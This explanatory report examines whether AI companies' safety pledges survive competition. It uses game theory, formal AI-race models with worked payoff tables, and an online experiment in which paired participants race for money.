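# How well AI developers' stated intentions predict what they do under competition

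## Intentions, commitments and competition: the basic ideas

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have described how they intend to handle its dangers in founding charters, statements of principle, pledges to governments and policies on when a new model is too dangerous to release. They also sell competing products, and a company that holds back a model for safety risks losing customers, investors and staff to competitors that release theirs. A legislator deciding whether a voluntary pledge makes a law unnecessary, for example, needs to know how well such statements predict what companies do.

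On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories and pointed out that the industry leaders were warning about a technology they were building themselves. Their companies continued to release new models that year, with Anthropic releasing Claude 2 in July, OpenAI releasing GPT-4 Turbo in November and Google releasing Gemini in December.

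The sentence gave no one a task and prohibited nothing, so no signatory broke it by releasing a model. Signing it and then releasing one may still have been hypocritical. But a signatory could also fear the technology, expect others to build it regardless, and conclude that the safest course was to build it first and carefully. The release alone therefore doesn't show whether a signatory was cynical, sincerely worried, or someone who would gladly stop if the others did.

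### Four things and three gaps

Arguments about AI companies often fail to distinguish what an actor wants, what it promises, what it does, and the combined result of many actors' actions. Promises also vary in how specific they are. A company that says "We put safety first" is stating an intention, since it is only describing its aim. "We will publish an outside laboratory's test results before we release a model" is a commitment, because an outsider can later check whether the company kept it.

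A sincerity gap is a difference between what an actor wants and what it promises. It arises when the actor makes an insincere promise or changes its mind afterward. In a company, this change may happen because the founders who wrote a charter leave and their successors want something else.

A follow-through gap is the difference between what a developer promises and what it does. Competitive pressure, meaning the loss a developer expects if it moves more slowly or carefully than its rivals, can cause this gap even when the people in charge still believe in the promise. A developer may also be unable to do what it promised, for example if it committed to a safety test that nobody yet knows how to run. It may depart from a promise in a single decision or drift away from it in small steps that each look reasonable at the time.

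The last gap, between the act and the result, exists because the result depends on what all the companies do. A company can keep all its promises and still see the outcome it feared if a rival made no such promises or broke them.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, illustrated these ideas with an example from sport. After a stick blow to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, one player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to play without a helmet, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. Another, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one and did not care what anybody said. Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew Awrey did not wear a helmet. Awrey may never have meant it, may have lost interest in the idea, or may have feared a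 disadvantage on the ice, and spectators could not tell which by watching him play.

### When words carry information

Economists use "cheap talk" for a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. Such talk can still be informative if the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability while the employer does not. If a job above her ability would make Sally miserable, the employer can believe her, because lying would put her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays better and the employer can hardly monitor performance, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing.

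When talk is not convincing, a costly signal may be. This is an act that a sincere actor finds worth the sacrifice and an insincere one usually does not. Education is the textbook case. An employer can infer something about ability from a degree if able students find the work tolerable and less able ones would not do it for the same reward.

Promises about future conduct raise a further difficulty because the speaker can still choose whether to keep them. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if, once the listener believes it, the speaker gains by carrying it out. Two of their games show how the tests differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, partners in a joint venture each choose between high effort, which is cooperating, and low effort. In the stag hunt, two hunters each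 choose between cooperating to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, and hunting rabbits, which either can catch alone.

| What the players do | Payoffs, prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 each | 9 each |
| One cooperates, the other does not | 5 to the cooperator, 8 to the other | 0 to the cooperator, 8 to the other |
| Neither cooperates | 6 each | 7 each |

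In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of high effort fails both tests. Low effort gives a player a higher payoff whether the partner chooses high effort (8 rather than 7) or low effort (6 rather than 5), so a player whose promise is believed still has no reason to keep it. This is a collective-action problem because both players get 6 when each makes their own best choice, but both would get 7 if they chose high effort.

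The stag hunt is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to join earns 9 from the stag and 8 from rabbits. It is not self-signaling, because a hunter who privately means to catch rabbits still does better (8 against 7) if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk will still help a good deal. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting stag yields 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits yields 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*). A listener might therefore hesitate, since the stag is the better bet only when *p* is above 7/8.

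An AI company that offers to be careful as long as its rivals are too is like a hunter in a stag hunt, if the payoffs have the same structure. Whether they do is a question for formal models of races. The company's rivals may believe the offer is honest and still not be sure enough to act on it. The 2026 calls to slow AI development face this doubt.

Costly signals can make such an offer more believable. In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals in AI into four kinds. An actor can tie its hands, for example by publicly committing to test its models, so that backing down would damage its reputation. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems.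 Or it can bear reducible costs, which it incurs up front and may recover, for example by researching models whose workings people can interpret.

The list is useful, but a sacrifice alone proves little about a company's sincerity. The signal has to be one that an insincere company would lose more than it gained by sending. A public commitment constrains a company only if customers, employees or officials would punish a breach. Spending on safety research can also improve a product and attract recruits, so a company indifferent to catastrophe might spend the money too.

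### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A sincere promise can fail because it is no longer worth keeping when it falls due. This problem is called time inconsistency. New Year's resolutions are a familiar example. Someone may sincerely resolve in December to take up exercise, then prefer to stay in bed in January. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling asked why people find it so hard to do what they have already decided to do.

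Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott won the 2004 Nobel prize in economics partly for showing that governments have the same trouble even without any weakness of will. Suppose a government announces low inflation. If employers and workers believe it and settle on modest wages, a little surprise inflation would lower unemployment, so the government is tempted to allow it. Employers and workers foresee this temptation, according to the Nobel Prize website's account for general readers, so they discount the announcement and wages rise. The economy ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. Similarly, a government can promise favourable tax treatment to attract investment, but it has less reason to keep the promise once the factories are built.

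A company that promises to stop developing AI at a certain level of danger may have less reason to keep the promise when it falls due than it had when making it. When the company makes the promise, the dangerous model does not yet exist, and the promise immediately earns goodwill from regulators and recruits. By the time the promise falls due, the company has paid for the model and already received the goodwill, and a rival may have a similar model. This can happen even if the company was sincere and has learned nothing new. Kydland and Prescott attributed the same problem in economic policy to policymakers' inability to bind themselves in advance. According to the Nobel Prize announcement, their work shifted practical debate from individual policies toward institutions. For an AI company, that means asking who, other than its current managers, could make it keep its promise.

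### How good motives add up to bad results

Research on well-meant action with bad results is much older than AI. In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. People act in ignorance, because nobody could know enough. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider later effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They follow basic values that require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change people's behaviour and so prevent what it predicted. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped to spur the labour organisation that slowed the process down. Predictions about AI may instead help to bring about what they describe,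 since warning that a technology could overpower humanity also advertises its power.

Most of Merton's causes involve a single actor failing to see or consider something. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described how people who foresee the consequences can still act in ways that leave them all worse off. Herders share a pasture open to all, and each one who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does 5 in damage, spread evenly among them. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.5, so he adds the animal. When all ten do this, each gains 1 and loses 5, a net loss of 4.

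Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience, because people who heed them lose ground to people who don't. He argued instead for coercion that the people affected agree on together. Applied to AI, his argument implies that the developers who restrain themselves least would gradually come to dominate the field through competition.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades showing that people can escape the trap. She and her colleagues reviewed hundreds of case studies and found many groups of fishers, farmers and forest users who had managed a shared resource well for generations, often without a government forcing them to. In one comparison, 18 of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems performed well. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users helped make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated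 offences.

Laboratory experiments supported the same conclusion. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight participants tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource. Joint earnings were highest with 36 tokens in the shared resource. Theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and participants who could not talk put in even more. Talking face to face raised joint earnings substantially, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the maximum possible, after subtracting the fines.

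This weakens Hardin's pessimistic conclusion and suggests that talk between rivals can affect what they do. It is less certain how far this applies to AI. The leading developers are few and know one another, which helps. But new companies can enter, outsiders see little of what happens during development, and there is no agreed scale of penalties. Ostrom also found that groups failed, much as the standard theory predicts, when people did not know each other and could not communicate well enough to build agreements and sanctions.

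Schelling's work on hockey helmets offers a way to assess how much one actor's restraint matters. In a dilemma with many players, Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even when everyone else does not. If fewer players cooperate, they would be better off if none of them did. Sometimes the number of players outside the group matters instead. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, the remaining whalers gain nothing from restraint, however many of them there are. Schelling treats the players as identical, but a delay by the leading AI company changes more than the same delay by a company two years behind.

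Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978, reissued 2006) made famous the idea that a group's behaviour can differ from what its members intend. It used a model of neighbourhoods in which mild preferences about one's neighbours produce sharp segregation. In a passage that the mathematician Richard Elwes quotes, Schelling warned against "jumping to conclusions about individual intentions from observations of aggregates", and equally against inferring aggregates from individual intentions. By the same reasoning, a reckless race between AI developers does not prove that the developers themselves are reckless.

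A model in which good people produce a bad result doesn't show that a real bad result came about that way. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, praises the model's beauty but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America came about. Lawmakers and lenders created much of that segregation deliberately. Similarly, when a company says competition forced it to act as it did, that claim needs its own evidence.

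### The frontier developers and what they compete for

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are at the centre of most disputes about safety promises. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These companies compete for paying users, government contracts, capital, specialised chips and a small pool of researchers, all of which are easier to get for a company with the best model. Rivalry between countries intensifies this competition. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) reports Hassabis's warning that "race conditions" among companies or countries can drive reckless decisions. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that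 the companies all "succumb to the incentives". He also blamed them for those incentives, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. On this view, the companies created some of the competitive pressure themselves, so a record of their promises should also cover their lobbying.

### What to ask of a promise

The same four questions apply to a wartime physicist, an aircraft manufacturer and an AI company.

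1. What did the actor promise? The exact words matter, including any escape clause, which is wording that lets the actor drop a commitment under named conditions, such as a rival's conduct.
2. What pressure came? A promise that nothing has yet made expensive to keep has not had its test.
3. What did the actor do, and did its conduct change the result for everyone else?
4. What could an outsider have seen beforehand? After a promise fails, the warning signs look obvious, so only evidence available at the time counts: who had the power to enforce the promise, what breaking it would cost, and how the actor had behaved when an earlier promise became inconvenient.

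## When good intentions survive a race: the formal models

An AI company that sincerely offers to be careful as long as its rivals are may be in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Which one depends on how much it gains by being first, how much it minds a rival being first, and how much rushing adds to the danger. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races that relate these quantities. Nobody has measured the quantities well enough to forecast a real race, but the models can still show when a company that wants a safe outcome would act on that wish.

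### Two labs and two speeds

Suppose two labs are racing to build a very powerful AI system. Each chooses to go carefully or fast without knowing the other's choice. The winner's system causes a disaster 5% of the time if the winner was careful and 25% of the time if it was fast. Labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast lab beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each lab values its own safe win at 10 and a disaster at 0. It values its rival's safe win at *v*, which runs from 0 (as bad as a disaster) to 10 (the lab doesn't mind who wins).

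When both labs go carefully, each lab's expected payoff is 0.95 × (½ × 10 + ½ × *v*), or 4.75 + 0.475*v*. A lab that goes fast against a careful rival can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 from its own wins plus 0.1 × 0.95 × *v* from the rival's, for a total of 6.75 + 0.095*v*. The other two payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What the labs do | Lab's average payoff | *v* = 3 | *v* = 7 | *v* = 9.5 | Chance of disaster |
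|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go carefully | 4.75 + 0.475*v* | 6.2 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 5% |
| Lab goes fast, rival carefully | 6.75 + 0.095*v* | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 23% |
| Lab goes carefully, rival fast | 0.95 + 0.675*v* | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 23% |
| Both go fast | 3.75 + 0.375*v* | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 25% |

Against a careful rival, a developer does better by being careful than by being fast if 0.38*v* is more than 2, which means *v* is above about 5.3. Against a fast rival, being careful is better if 0.3*v* is more than 2.8, which means *v* is above about 9.3.

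When *v* is below 5.3, each lab goes fast whatever it expects of the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where at *v* = 3 both labs end up with 4.9 when they could have had 6.2. Between 5.3 and 9.3, the labs are in an assurance game, and each will go carefully if it is confident enough that the other will. Above 9.3, each goes carefully regardless, so they need no agreement.

Caring less about who wins therefore helps, but a lab has to be almost indifferent before its motives alone make it careful. Over the wide middle range, the result depends on what each lab believes about the other. At *v* = 7, being careful is the better choice only if the lab thinks its rival is more than 51% likely to be careful. The threshold is 78% at *v* = 6 and only 7% at *v* = 9. Two labs with identical and fairly generous motives could end up with either a 5% or a 25% risk of disaster, and an outsider who knew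 their motives exactly couldn't predict which.

People disagree about which of these games AI developers are playing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and reject the prisoner's dilemma reading. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level.) They argue that racing adds to several risks, that its supporters may overestimate the prize, and that racing by a country or company makes its opponents more likely to race. Some company leaders also talk like players in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about supporting a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis replied "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "I would prefer that," according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). But such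 answers are not binding, and a lab with *v* = 3 would also like its rival to believe them, since going fast earns it 7.0 against a careful rival and 4.9 against a fast one.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four correspond to payoffs in the table: a large shared gain when everyone is careful, a large shared loss when nobody is, little harm to a company that is careful when its rivals aren't, and little profit for one that goes fast when its rivals are careful. The remaining condition, trust, is the probability each lab assigns to the other being careful. Trust only helps in the middle range of *v*. Below 5.3, even a lab that fully trusted its rival would go fast.

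### Rivalry, crowding and information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams, each of which chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. An enmity of 0.3 corresponds to *v* = 7 in the two-lab example. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

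The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching another team win. But it would already have won one race in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that is more than 1, teams choose full safety. More enmity and more teams both lower the level of safety.

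Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

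Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell when the race is close. However, when *μ* and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

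A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that teams compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners when they learn that they are level. The danger of publishing capabilities therefore depends on how close the race is, so the finding doesn't support a general warning against openness. The paper also found that races in which a small lead brings a large advantage are usually at least as dangerous as other races.

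The number of teams is also hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer organisations train frontier models, and a programme with no chance of winning gives the leaders no reason to hurry.

### Racing when the prize is a bad bet

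*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Suppose, for example, that AGI causes a disaster half the time, whoever builds it. Each firm values a disaster at −20, its own safe success at 10 and a rival's safe success at 0. If one firm stays out while its rival builds AGI, it can expect −10. If it joins and has an even chance of winning the race, it can expect −7.5, because it faces the same risk of disaster but also has a one in four chance of gaining 10. So the firm does better by joining, even though it expects a loss. But if the rival stayed out, the firm would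 stay out too, since building AGI alone would give it −5 and not building it would give it 0. This is an assurance game, and both firms would be better off under a rule that stopped them both.

Company leaders can therefore warn that AI might cause human extinction, build it anyway and ask for regulation without lying. Bueno de Mesquita said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms asking for industry-wide rules may have motives other than public spirit. They may want them because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

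This explanation works just as well for a firm that cares only about profit. A firm may also want rules because they could mainly protect established companies, as critics of government intervention warn, and the model leaves this motive out. So a sincere request for rules is weak evidence of how a company will behave without them.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies related reasoning to the United States and China. Standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait, but both countries are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could bring a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a preemption game, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first.

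### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two profit-seeking firms that can reset their speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, between those two speeds. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

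In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can either race or pace, where pacing means keeping capability level with safety. The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster. Suppose that progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of 0.5. If only one paces, it gives up 1, because its rival still advances at full speed. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing from a level start. When it is above 1, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival races would gain by slowing for a while. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations.

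In that middle range, a firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until a rival catches up, while the rival never slows, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small but enough to make a profit-seeking firm race.

When the hazard is low, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so neither trust nor monitoring would slow them. This differs from the two-lab example, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms count only their own lost profits, though a disaster could do far more harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took some of that wider harm into account.

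Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice that a developer has sped up until the resulting model is released. In the formal model, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement gains a lead equal to this delay multiplied by 1 − *g*. If safety advances at half speed, a six-month delay gives the firm the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. When the hazard lies between the two limits, and never rises above the upper one however far capability runs ahead, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. They name METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as a candidate.

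This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous because teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to judge how hard to compete. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping its word.

Even so, faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart, and that fear their rival may never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In one example, each firm believes there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the same time. With faster news this breaks down, because each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop.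 Stopping first and waiting for the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 periods. So a modest improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement that depended on firms stopping together.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

In the two-lab example, one lab's care lowers the chance of disaster only from 25% to 23%, because the fast rival nearly always wins. That is a tenth of the reduction both labs could achieve together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a much more detailed model to study the same question. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research,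 and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, rivals respond | 35% at the rivals | not given | 57% |
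| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose freely, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab that almost entirely gives up capability research therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same rule would achieve if it applied to every lab. A less drastic slowdown to 10% does about as well by this measure, achieving 30% of the reduction from a common 10% rule. Gan adds that a voluntary pledge to go at the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again, and applies this reasoning to a White House accord of September 2026.

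To explain why the labs race so fast, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept the delay for a 0.25% reduction, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires 8.3%. The same loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and another 0.5 points arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

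The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab is first made to count the full danger of its own research, removing the contest then closes 39% of that same gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

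Many of these numbers also began as assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The racing outcome is therefore an input, and the model's only results are for the slower scenarios. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the growth of computing power and how the danger divides between having a powerful model and training a stronger one. Finally, Gan set how quickly safety research reduces risk so that the risk under a strict safety regime would be 40%.

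The fit fails under several conditions. If takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on a 50% share. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. The fit also fails if full-speed development carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, since labs would then exceed 50% even without a contest. AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe in the surveys Gan cites are below that, at 5% to 10%, although the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these overall estimates. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down at all.

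Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company acting alone. In their model, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small act of restraint depends on the number of labs and the ratio of the prize to what a losing lab keeps. With two labs, the rival slows. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and with five, only if it is more than fifteen times. Otherwise they speed up. Gan's main example is exactly at the three-lab threshold.

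The labs in Gan's model also fix their pace in advance, so they cannot reward a rival that slows or punish one that speeds up. The 27% figure therefore describes restraint that rivals cannot reciprocate over time. When rivals can watch and respond, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader's slowdown can begin lasting restraint by both firms. How much one company's good conduct changes the outcome thus depends mainly on its rivals.

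### Does safety really cost speed?

All these arguments assume that a company must give something up to be safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* states that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. *To regulate or not* (2019) models how safe and unsafe strategies spread among competing developers, and assumes that safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's level of safety from its score.

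The two-lab example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a fast lab beats a careful one only 60% of the time instead of 90%, all else equal. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even for a lab that sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The labs no longer race, because rushing adds too little to the chance of winning.

Askell and colleagues state the assumption more carefully than most. A company in a race will cut some safety work if that work adds less speed than the next best use of the same money and staff, even if it adds some. They also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that comes later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulation to become clear. They say their analysis covers pessimistic cases, in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage.

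Safety work that succeeds can also make companies go faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but under a common rule the same safety effort would cut it to about 4%. In the two-lab example, better safety methods can raise the overall risk. If they cut the fast winner's risk from 25% to 10%, two labs with *v* = 7 that had trusted each other to go carefully would both go fast, and the chance of disaster would double from 5% to 10%.

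A developer with a large lead faces less of a trade-off between winning and safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager show that a big enough subsidy to one developer lets it win the race and reach a high level of safety. The result supports the argument that a careful company should try to get ahead, but only if its lead is secure and it uses the advantage to improve safety. The subsidy also has to go to a company that cares about safety, and companies that don't care have an incentive to claim that they do.

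Whether safety costs a company anything also depends on who pays when its products fail. Customers who can recognise a dangerous product avoid it, and courts can make its maker pay for the harm. Askell and colleagues think both pressures are weaker for AI, because customers cannot easily judge a complex model, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

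## Experiments and field data on competition and conduct

Race models show what a company would do if it weighed the payoffs correctly and acted on them. Real people may misjudge the payoffs, copy each other, or refuse to cut corners even when they would gain from it. Some researchers have tested how people behave by putting them into small races for money, and others have studied how ordinary businesses behave when they have competitors nearby.

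### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points equally.

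Only a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in five rounds out of nine had a 50% chance of losing everything.

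These are the average payoffs, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the race is an assurance game. A player choosing between these two courses should play Safe at 60% only if the rival is more than 68% likely to do so, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. People who weighed the payoffs this way would have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%.

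Fernández Domingos and Han predicted roughly that when they preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data. The prediction failed, because participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by which of six gambles each person picked, to predict who would play Unsafe, but the choice of gamble did not predict this.

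The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the others was statistically significant only before adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, so it may not show that the lower risk made people bolder. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their original hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice when the others stay the same. The third column below shows each coefficient as its effect on a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

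| Factor | Coefficient | Chance of Unsafe, up from 50% | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 65% | 0.002 |
| Player is one step behind | 0.296 | 57% | 0.048 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 55% | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first figure is for players whose own last move was Safe, and the second is for rounds after both players had chosen Safe.

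Exploratory findings like these deserve less weight than a successful prediction would have. A *p* value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Researchers who search their data for patterns will sometimes find one by luck, and the *p* value doesn't reflect how many they looked for.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is no longer statistically significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again.

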